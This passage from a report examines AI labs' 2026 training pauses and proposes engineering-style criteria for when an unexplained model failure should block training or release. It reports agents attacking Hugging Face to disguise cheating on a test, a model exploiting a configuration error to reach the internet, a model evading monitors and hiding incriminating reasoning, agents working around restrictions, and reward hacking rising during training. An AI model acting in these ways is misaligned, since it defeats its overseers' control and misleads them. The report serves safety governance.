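*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary posted on LessWrong, praises parts of the plan but argues that OpenAI is wrong to see the problem as "mostly prosaic". It also complains that the technical report quotes almost none of the models' reasoning, which makes the causal account hard for outsiders to judge.

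### What the outside investigators could examine

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had three researchers investigate the incident. OpenAI first planned for them to spend two days at its offices, then invited them back twice, for six days in all. It limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, and nearly everything the researchers read came from the last week. The researchers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions for the investigation: which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did, why they did it, whether they hid their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the test itself contributed.

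The agreement left out most of what someone deciding whether to resume training would want to know. METR did not investigate how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or planned fixes. METR's proposal for such investigations, published the day before it reached the agreement, had covered most of these questions.

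The researchers couldn't run the main model either. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze them. METR estimates that Sol accounted for about 5% of the activity in the incident. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* objected that relying on Sol would fail catastrophically if the models were scheming together. METR acknowledges that its AI analysts were often unreliable and that their work was hard to check.

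Even so, the investigation improved the explanation. OpenAI's technical report says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR found that they had worked out within hours how to produce the answers, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could make their cheating look legitimate. If METR is right, hiding the answers better would not have removed the main motive for the attack.

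Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report omits the exact prompt the agents received. An outsider would need that prompt to repeat the test with different instructions.

METR called the investigation an excellent precedent. It took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, but METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where it notes otherwise. METR also says the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its decisions while drafting, but it stands by its findings.

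### Astra's release and another pause

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, eight days after saying that its largest run was still on hold. Astra was not involved in the July incident. The case for releasing it was based on better results in alignment tests, stronger protections against misuse, and monitoring whenever the public version uses tools. On September 9, OpenAI updated the system card, which includes the caution that finding no failures in tests doesn't establish reliability.

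OpenAI was relying more on reading its models' reasoning to monitor them, but that reasoning was becoming less informative. The company found that Astra can control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol can and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded on sabotage tasks. Astra's training also had not removed the tendency to go beyond a task, since it attacked outside targets in the UK AI Security Institute's tests.

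At the end of September, OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models again. One of its research models had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练，但切断互联网防止意外* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Bloomberg's coverage, adds that the model connected to another company's chatbot. OpenAI had spent part of the August pause trying to prevent this sort of escape.

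After the July incident, OpenAI had closed some connections between its training environments and the outside world, but kept others for logging, measurement and checking identities. When it had its own agents attack these remaining services, they found weaknesses in nearly all of them that gave limited access to the internet. This tested containment much better than waiting for the next accident would have. The NTSB wanted the 787's battery tested the same way, by causing the failure on purpose.

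OpenAI announced on October 23, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, that it had strengthened its containment and was resuming frontier training. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that internal use of OpenAI's most advanced systems also resumed. The models will train without internet access until OpenAI believes its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of unauthorized actions online. 凤凰网 does not say whether the resumed training included the large run held back in August, so it is unclear whether OpenAI ever found the evidence of alignment it was waiting for.

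### Anthropic's pauses

In mid-August, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused training of some unreleased models for several weeks. If the pause began soon after the incidents that prompted it, which Anthropic had reported in late July, then it was probably already under way when Anthropic made its mid-August statement.

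In one of those incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a cybersecurity test run by the UK AI Security Institute. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports Anthropic's explanation that the model engaged in "motivated reasoning", keeping its initial belief that it was in a simulation despite evidence that it was on the live internet. It was also willing to do harm to finish its task. Anthropic, like OpenAI, pointed to its reinforcement learning environments as a source of the problem.

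Telling the model plainly that the targets are real would test part of this explanation. If the attacks continued, the mistaken belief couldn't be the whole cause. Anthropic's main remedies would work in either case. It built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test and alerts a person, and it cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. It also said it would work with METR on an outside review.

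In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In a July case that Fortune covered, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, who marked it as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

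The model's tendency to work around restrictions is a pattern that still needs an explanation. Whatever the cause, the suspension protects outside websites during evaluations, but some of the actions had happened during ordinary internal use. The suspension also makes the tests less realistic, because customers' models use the internet. A developer that tests its models offline, or trains them offline as OpenAI now does, has to predict how they will behave online, where they can do more harm.

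Anthropic's November decision to delay pretraining by at least six weeks was different because no incident prompted it. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work, and might extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic didn't say what would count as satisfactory progress. The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, which suggests that the delay's main value lies in the work Anthropic does during those weeks.

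### How people reacted

OpenAI's pause was more disruptive than some critics thought. Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's alignment work, said in August that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal", according to Forkast. The critics thought too little had stopped. In *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now*, an online discussion of the August announcement, one commenter pointed out that OpenAI had apparently paused only some of its training, and only for two weeks.

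Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, called the summer's pauses a good first step. But he told Nolan that the industry needed predictable, verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions, and that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator on AI, wanted companies to pause before an incident next time. Anthropic did that with its November delay. But the delay came less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut, and its shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement.

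That rise will strengthen the suspicion that pauses are partly publicity. In September, Nolan had described the two companies as apparently competing to look attentive to safety without slowing down enough to lose customers. The rise also counts slightly against the claim that investors will punish any company that waits, although one morning's trading is very weak evidence. A company can have good reason to pause and still benefit from it, so the publicity matters less than whether outsiders can check what the pause achieved. They mostly can't, because the conditions for resuming were too vague.

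Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, was more positive. Axios reports that she saw the August pause as a possible guide for handling safety concerns. In her view, pacing means that companies take as long as they need to meet reasonable safety standards. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort. He expected the length and strength of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a company to verify alignment internally. Toner's approach would work best if companies published the standard before they began a pause.

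OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and a committee of its foundation's board helped review the response to the July incident. But in each of these cases, the company that built the model also set the condition for resuming and judged whether it had met that condition.

| Case | Trigger | What stopped | Explanation | Containment | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, long-running model, by July | New failures in internal use | Staff access | Failures studied and turned into tests | Monitoring of whole tasks | New tests and safeguards; limited access restored |
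| OpenAI, two-week halt, August | July incident and Astra's hacking ability | Reinforcement learning on models meant for deployment | Triggers partly known, origin in training suspected | Stronger isolation and monitoring | Safer research environments and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, largest run, August | Same as the two-week halt | Largest planned reinforcement learning run | Same as the two-week halt | Same as the two-week halt | "More evidence of alignment"; unclear whether the run has started |
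| Anthropic, August | Two incidents reported in July | Training of some unreleased models, for several weeks | Mistaken belief and training environments suspected | Automatic blocking and less internet access | Unclear |
| OpenAI, late September | Model gained internet access | Training of the most advanced models, until October 23 | Configuration error found | Training without internet access | Stronger containment; internet access stays off until OpenAI trusts its safeguards |
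| Anthropic, October | Unintended actions on real websites | Live internet access in internal evaluations | A pattern of working around restrictions | No live internet in those evaluations | Unclear |
| Anthropic, November | No incident | Pretraining of the next model, for at least six weeks | No particular failure to explain | Tighter security for the weights | Satisfactory progress on security and alignment by January |

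## Criteria for when an unexplained failure should block a step

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly paused training in 2026 without saying precisely what would let them resume. A developer that wants to set a condition in advance has to decide which failures deserve a gate, which step the gate should block and what should open it. Six questions can help:

1. How bad is the worst plausible result?
2. Can anyone reverse it?
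3. Is there a bound on the failure rate that holds for the intended use?
4. Is there containment that works whatever the cause?
5. How does the failure change as models become more capable?
6. How far up the ladder of explanation is it, from a bare record of the failure to a tested account of its cause?

How severe and how reversible a failure is determines whether it should block a step at all. Bounding, containing or explaining the failure may then justify lifting the block. How the failure changes as models become more capable determines whether the block should also cover the next training run. These questions are this report's own synthesis. Nobody has tested them as a set, but most have precedents in engineering.

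### Starting from the harm

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on the systems of large airliners, sorts failures into five classes by their effects. The worse the effect, the less often the failure may happen:

| Class | Typical effect | Highest rate allowed per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Some discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
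| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people other than the crew | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

These rates don't transfer directly to AI, where a task or a conversation is a more natural unit than an hour. But it is still useful to follow the same order and set the acceptable level of harm before seeing the test results, because a developer that does this will find it harder to settle for whatever rate the model achieves.

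The FAA also generally doesn't accept a calculated rate as enough to show that a catastrophic failure is sufficiently improbable, because the data and assumptions behind the rate are uncertain, as they were in Boeing's estimate for the 787 battery. With narrow exceptions, it also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. An engineer can apply that rule without knowing any failure rate. By the same rule, a system is badly designed if one invented fact is enough to kill a patient, however rarely the model invents facts.

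The US military's safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, classes significant environmental damage as "critical" if it is reversible and "catastrophic" if it isn't. For software, engineers consider how much control it has instead of its failure rate, which is hard to determine and can't be drawn from past data. If a mistake could kill someone, software that acts autonomously needs analysis down to its code, while software that only informs a person's decision may need less. A developer could similarly grade an AI agent by how much it can do before anyone can intervene. But the developer couldn't do the analysis that the military requires for the most dangerous software, because a language model's behavior isn't written in code that anyone can read.

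The question about the worst plausible result needs a test for "plausible", since people can imagine a path to disaster from almost any failure. One reasonable test is whether every step on the path has happened somewhere, even if the whole sequence hasn't. For example, models invent details, doctors rely on summaries, and patients die of allergic reactions, so a death from an invented detail in a summary is plausible. This test could miss a new kind of harm, so a developer should use it only to raise its estimate of the severity.

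### Why the answers should not become a score

Manufacturers have long ranked known failures with *failure mode and effects analysis*. Engineers list the ways a part or process can go wrong and traditionally score each one from 1 to 10 on how severe it is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect. They multiply the three scores and prioritize the failures with the highest results.

This method can rank a trivial failure above a dangerous one, which is a reason not to apply it to the six questions. Suppose a model occasionally recommends a fatal dose of a drug. With a severity of 10, an occurrence of 2 and a detection score of 3, this failure gets 10 × 2 × 3 = 60 points. The same model often attributes jokes to the wrong comedian, which gets 2 × 8 × 5 = 80 points, so the developer would fix the misattributions first.

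*A Critical Comparison of Alternative Risk Priority Numbers* (Ciani, Guidi and Patrizi, 2019) describes further defects. Twenty-four different combinations of scores multiply to 60. The scores also aren't proportional to what they represent. If an occurrence score of 5 means that a failure happens twice as often as a score of 4, the product should double, but with a severity score of 3 and a detection score of 5, it rises only from 60 to 75. Adding the scores instead of multiplying them creates even more ties. Ciani and colleagues still consider the traditional method suitable in many real cases, because the alternatives also have drawbacks. For an unexplained failure, though, at least one of the scores may be little better than a guess, and a low guess can offset a high severity score.

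American and German car industry groups dropped the multiplied score from their joint handbook in April 2019, according to Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number*. Engineers now look up each combination of scores in a table, which assigns it a high, medium or low priority and gives severity the most weight. *Advancing PFMEA Decision-Making* (Komatina, Marinković and colleagues, 2025) applied both methods to sewing leather upholstery and found a high-priority failure with a lower multiplied score than a medium-priority one. A table also suits the six questions, because a good answer to one can't always make up for a bad answer to another.

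### Putting the argument in writing

A developer also has to explain how it arrived at its answers, and a safety case gives it a format for doing so. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) recounts that British nuclear regulation introduced safety cases in 1965. It argues that most proposals for frontier AI leave out half of the method because they concentrate on showing, just before release, that a model doesn't misbehave in tests. Engineers consider an aircraft safe because of the choices they made throughout its development, and flight tests are only part of the evidence.

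Starting a safety case early is particularly useful for unexplained failures, because a developer who adds to it throughout training will have a record of when a failure first appeared and what had changed just before. If the developer starts a week before launch, nobody may have kept this information.

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose that the decision-maker list what they don't understand, recording how well they grasp each item and whether the decision depends on it. A gap can remain if the decision doesn't depend on it. Otherwise the decision-maker has to close the gap, give good reasons for trusting someone else's understanding, or not make the decision. Such a list could have helped NASA before the *Challenger* launch, because the launch depended on how the O-rings would behave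 in the cold and nobody knew. Barrett and colleagues applied their method to two scenarios, but they haven't yet tried out their tests of whether a decision-maker understands the case.

### Which step to block

The table below turns the six questions into decisions. "Serious" means someone could die or suffer lasting harm, and "catastrophic" means many deaths or a loss of control over the model.

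| Answers to the questions | Step to block | What would open the gate |
|---|---|---|
| The harm is minor, or people can reverse it in time | None | No gate, but the developer publishes the failure rate and keeps measuring it |
| The harm is serious in one use, and somebody can keep the model out of that use | That use | A bound that holds for the use, or containment that has passed tests with deliberate failures |
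| The harm is serious, and the developer can't keep the model out of the dangerous uses | All public release | Containment that users can't remove, or a tested explanation and a fix that works on new cases |
| The model could do serious harm through its access to computer systems | Internal use with that access | Containment that has survived deliberate attempts to break it |
| The harm could be catastrophic in a more capable model, and the failure is growing or nobody can project it | The next training run, or the rest of the current one | A tested explanation that has correctly predicted the failure in a somewhat larger model, or containment strong enough for the model that the run will produce |

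More than one row can apply to the same failure. A bound is enough to allow deployment for a single use, but not a general release, because a general release exposes the model to attackers and to uses that nobody has sampled. The conditions for a training run are the strictest because there is no finished model to test.

Warnings to users, such as a notice that a chatbot can make mistakes, don't count as containment here. Under *MIL-STD-882E*, engineers should first try to remove a hazard, then reduce it by changing the design, then add protective devices, and then install alarms. Signs, including notices like this one, come last, along with procedures and training, and the standard advises against relying on these measures alone when the harm could be critical or catastrophic.

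### Invented citations in a chat assistant

A chat assistant that invents citations usually wastes people's time. It can do more harm, and judges have fined lawyers for filing invented cases in court. But a reader can look up a reference before relying on it, and a correction repairs most of the damage.

The failure is common enough to measure. If a developer checks 10,000 citations from real conversations and finds that 200 don't exist, the rate is 2%, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points. The failure is also unusually easy to contain, because software can search for each citation in library catalogs and court databases and remove the ones it can't find. This works whether the model was misled by a familiar name or learned to guess. The search won't catch a real paper that doesn't support the claim it's cited for, so the developer has to measure those errors separately.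 Larger models will probably invent fewer citations, but the improvement could be slow if citations resemble the fictional software packages that Dasu and colleagues asked about.

The developer can therefore release the assistant and train its successor without fully explaining the failure. But a tool that files legal documents without anyone reading them should have its own release condition. A suitable one would be that the search is running and lawyers have checked 3,000 of the remaining citations without finding any that misrepresent their source. This would support an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on the rate of misrepresentation in the remaining citations.

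### An agent that acts on medical records

Suppose an agent reads patients' records, updates their medication lists and renews prescriptions, and nobody checks its work. If it wrongly records that a patient has no allergies, the patient could die of an allergic reaction, which correcting the record afterward would not undo.

The aviation limit for failures that might kill a small number of people is 1 in 10 million. To show that the agent met this limit on each action, the hospital would need 30 million actions without a harmful error. At five minutes per check, checking them would take one person about 1,250 working years. The limit is probably too strict, because doctors and nurses make mistakes too. If they made a harmful error in 1 of every 10,000 such actions (an invented figure), the hospital would need only 30,000 actions without one to show that the agent was no worse, which would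 take 2,500 hours to check.

A large hospital could tolerate that, but an average doesn't show whether errors are clustered. The agent might misread one unusual record format every time it appears and harm many patients in one night before anyone notices.

Containment looks more promising. The hospital could require the agent to identify the passage in the record that supports each action, and use separate software to block the action if the passage doesn't support it. To test this software, engineers would plant false statements in the agent's work. If the software caught all of 1,000 planted errors, we could conclude that it misses at most about 3 in 1,000 errors of that kind. Combined with an agent that makes at most one harmful error in 10,000 actions, this gives

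1/10,000 × 3/1,000 = 3 in 10 million

The calculation assumes that real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones. That could easily be wrong, especially if the checking software uses a similar language model with the same blind spots. The design still follows the FAA's rule about single failures, because a patient comes to harm only if the agent makes an error and the check misses it.

Researchers don't understand confabulation in long agent tasks well enough for an explanation to justify lifting this block. Until the hospital has tested its containment, the agent should only draft changes for a person to approve. The block doesn't have to cover the model's other uses. However, a developer may not know how a hospital uses its model, particularly if anyone can download the weights. In that case, the hospital or its regulator has to enforce the block.

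### Reward hacking that rises during training

A developer's monitor might find reward hacking in 1% of coding tasks early in a reinforcement learning run, then in 4%, then in 12%. Cheating on a practice task harms nobody directly, but Anthropic's 2025 experiments linked it to wider misbehavior, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. A much more capable model with the same tendency might do catastrophic harm.

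A bound on the failure rate is of little use because the rate keeps changing. The trend is also hard to interpret, since a more capable model may simply find more loopholes. Isolating the training environment protects outsiders during the run, but the finished model could keep the behavior when it is put to use. The developer should stop the run and withdraw the latest version from internal work that gives it broad access.

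The developer has a good chance of explaining this failure because it can repeat part of the run. Suppose it suspects that the cause is a group of tasks whose scoring programs are easy to fool. It can take the copy of the model saved when the cheating rate was 1% and train two versions from it, one on the original tasks and one on the same tasks with repaired scoring. It records in advance how often it expects each version to cheat on tasks that neither has trained on. If cheating rises only in the version trained on the original tasks, the developer has good evidence of the cause. If it rises in both, the explanation is wrong or incomplete and the step stays blocked.

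The developer shouldn't lower the rate of cheating by penalizing whatever its monitor detects, because the model may learn to hide its cheating. It should keep a second monitor out of the training and require that both monitors detect less cheating. Before moving to a larger model, it would also have to predict, with rough accuracy, the rate of cheating in a model of intermediate size. When training resumes, the developer should set a rate, perhaps 2%, at which it will stop the run again.

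### The incentive not to look

Blocking a step because of known but unexplained failures penalizes developers for finding them. A company that searches carefully is more likely to have to delay its model than one that barely looks.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that developers have an incentive to suppress records of dangers unless the law requires such records. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, describe similar behavior in other industries. For example, when some US states didn't require companies to report the theft of encrypted data, companies stayed silent even if the thief had also taken the key. Firms that expect lawsuits may also deliberately keep fewer records.

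A developer can also miss failures without hiding anything. *Deviant Machines* (2026) notes that OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of the samples in the training runs behind two of its reported cases. If a monitor covers a random fifth of a run and finds 50 incidents, we should expect about 250 in the whole run. Existing law does little to help, because nearly all the incidents that *Deviant Machines* examines appear to fall outside California's definition of what developers must report.

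Skipping a search for failures should count against a step at least as much as a bad result would. *MIL-STD-882E* requires a program that hasn't done the required work on its most critical software to record the risk as high. A manager must then decide whether to pay for the work or seek formal acceptance of a high risk. An AI developer could similarly list the searches required for each step and assume the worst plausible result for any it skips. Outsiders should help write the list, because a company's own testers may not think of what a child would ask, for example. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) observes that these testers are mostly adults with technical jobs, who look for the failures that people like them can imagine.

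Employees and users will notice failures that the required searches miss, and they need a safe way to report them. Aviation's voluntary reporting system is a possible model. Pilots and other aviation workers report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes their names, and the FAA generally can't use the reports to punish them. NASA has received more than two million reports since the system began in 1975. Near misses are valuable because they are common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of the reported incidents caused no harm.

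AI companies might not take part, though. By 2022, only 23 of about 800 companies had joined a similar system that NASA runs for American railroads. AI companies compete intensely and are reluctant to share details of their models. Unions help run another of the aviation programs, but AI companies' employees have almost no unions. Wei and Heim also find that few reporting systems succeed at both learning from incidents and punishing those responsible, because fear of punishment discourages reports. The law should probably require reports of serious harm, while an agency with no power to punish collects reports of near misses.

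### Explanations that arrive too easily

If explaining a failure is enough to unblock a step, a company that is losing money while the step is blocked will tend to find an explanation. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) predicts that developers who write a safety case will engage in motivated reasoning. They might, for instance, test a model's hacking ability on tasks that are unlikely to reveal it. The paper suggests systematically searching for evidence against every part of the argument.

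Barrett and colleagues list useful questions for such a search, including whether the argument leaves out awkward facts and whether it depends on defining the system too narrowly. xAI's explanation of Grok's behavior had the second problem because it stopped at the system prompt.

Ryan Greenblatt argues that safety cases are bad for people's reasoning and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of evidence from throughout development, but they share his worry about documents that only rubber-stamp a decision. Greenblatt's criticism seems right for a safety case that the release team both writes and approves.

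Written predictions protect against false explanations better than a well-argued document does. Before the decisive experiment, the developer should state the failure rates it expects, and somebody who gains nothing from the release should choose the test cases. The developer also has to report failed experiments, because if it tests 20 false explanations, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass.

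### Gates that never open

Decision-makers may keep blocking a step because they expect more blame for a harmful release than for a long delay. The public can identify the victims of a bad model, but rarely the people a delayed model would have helped.

A time limit can counter this, but its effect should depend on the harm. If the harm is reversible, the step could go ahead with monitoring after 90 days unless the gatekeeper gives written reasons to extend the block. The time limit should start only when the developer has finished the required searches, so that the developer can't wait it out. If the harm is irreversible, the block should stay in place after the deadline, but the gatekeeper should still have to make a decision, such as allowing a narrower use, continuing the investigation or abandoning the step. Permissions should also have an end date.

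British safety regulation requires a company to reduce a risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. The same standard could be used to decide when to stop investigating a failure. A gatekeeper could then approve a step without a full explanation, but the developer would have to show that it had tried the affordable experiments. The standard is a poor fit for catastrophic failures, because nobody can say what a further reduction is worth without some idea of how likely the catastrophe is.

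### Who should open and close a gate

In February 2003 the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch. Foam had come loose on earlier flights, and NASA had gradually accepted this, much as it had accepted the damaged O-rings.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) recommended an independent engineering authority with no responsibility for the schedule or the budget. Only this authority could waive a technical standard, and it would verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. Board member Stephen Turcotte, quoted by Warwick in FlightGlobal, said, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins".

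The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly. AI developers need a similar arrangement, because a release team that can call a failure a harmless quirk can avoid a gate without asking for a waiver.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) recommends that safety staff at AI companies report to people outside the management chain responsible for releases. Those staff could delay or stop a release, and the release managers could not overrule them. Safety objections would require a written reply. Each more capable model would also need its own evidence of safety, even if its predecessor's record was uneventful.

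Formal independence can still erode. Barkett and colleagues describe how Boeing employees, acting as FAA representatives, did much of the 737 MAX safety analysis that the FAA was supposed to oversee. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019. Outside AI experts are also at a disadvantage because people mostly learn to evaluate frontier models by building them, and that knowledge accumulates inside the companies. A reviewer who can't run the model or see how it was trained has to rely on the developer's account.

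Blocking a step should be easier than lifting the block. Any member of staff on call should be able to stop a step for a few days, much as OpenAI now expects when nobody can show that a serious alert is false. A safety team outside the release chain could lift a block on a single use or on internal access. For a general release or a training run where a catastrophe is possible, the developer should also need the agreement of an outside body with access to the model and its training records. Neither California's law nor New York's gives any agency that role. In the meantime, a company could create the role by contract if it chose a reviewer before the failure appeared and promised not to go ahead without the reviewer's consent.
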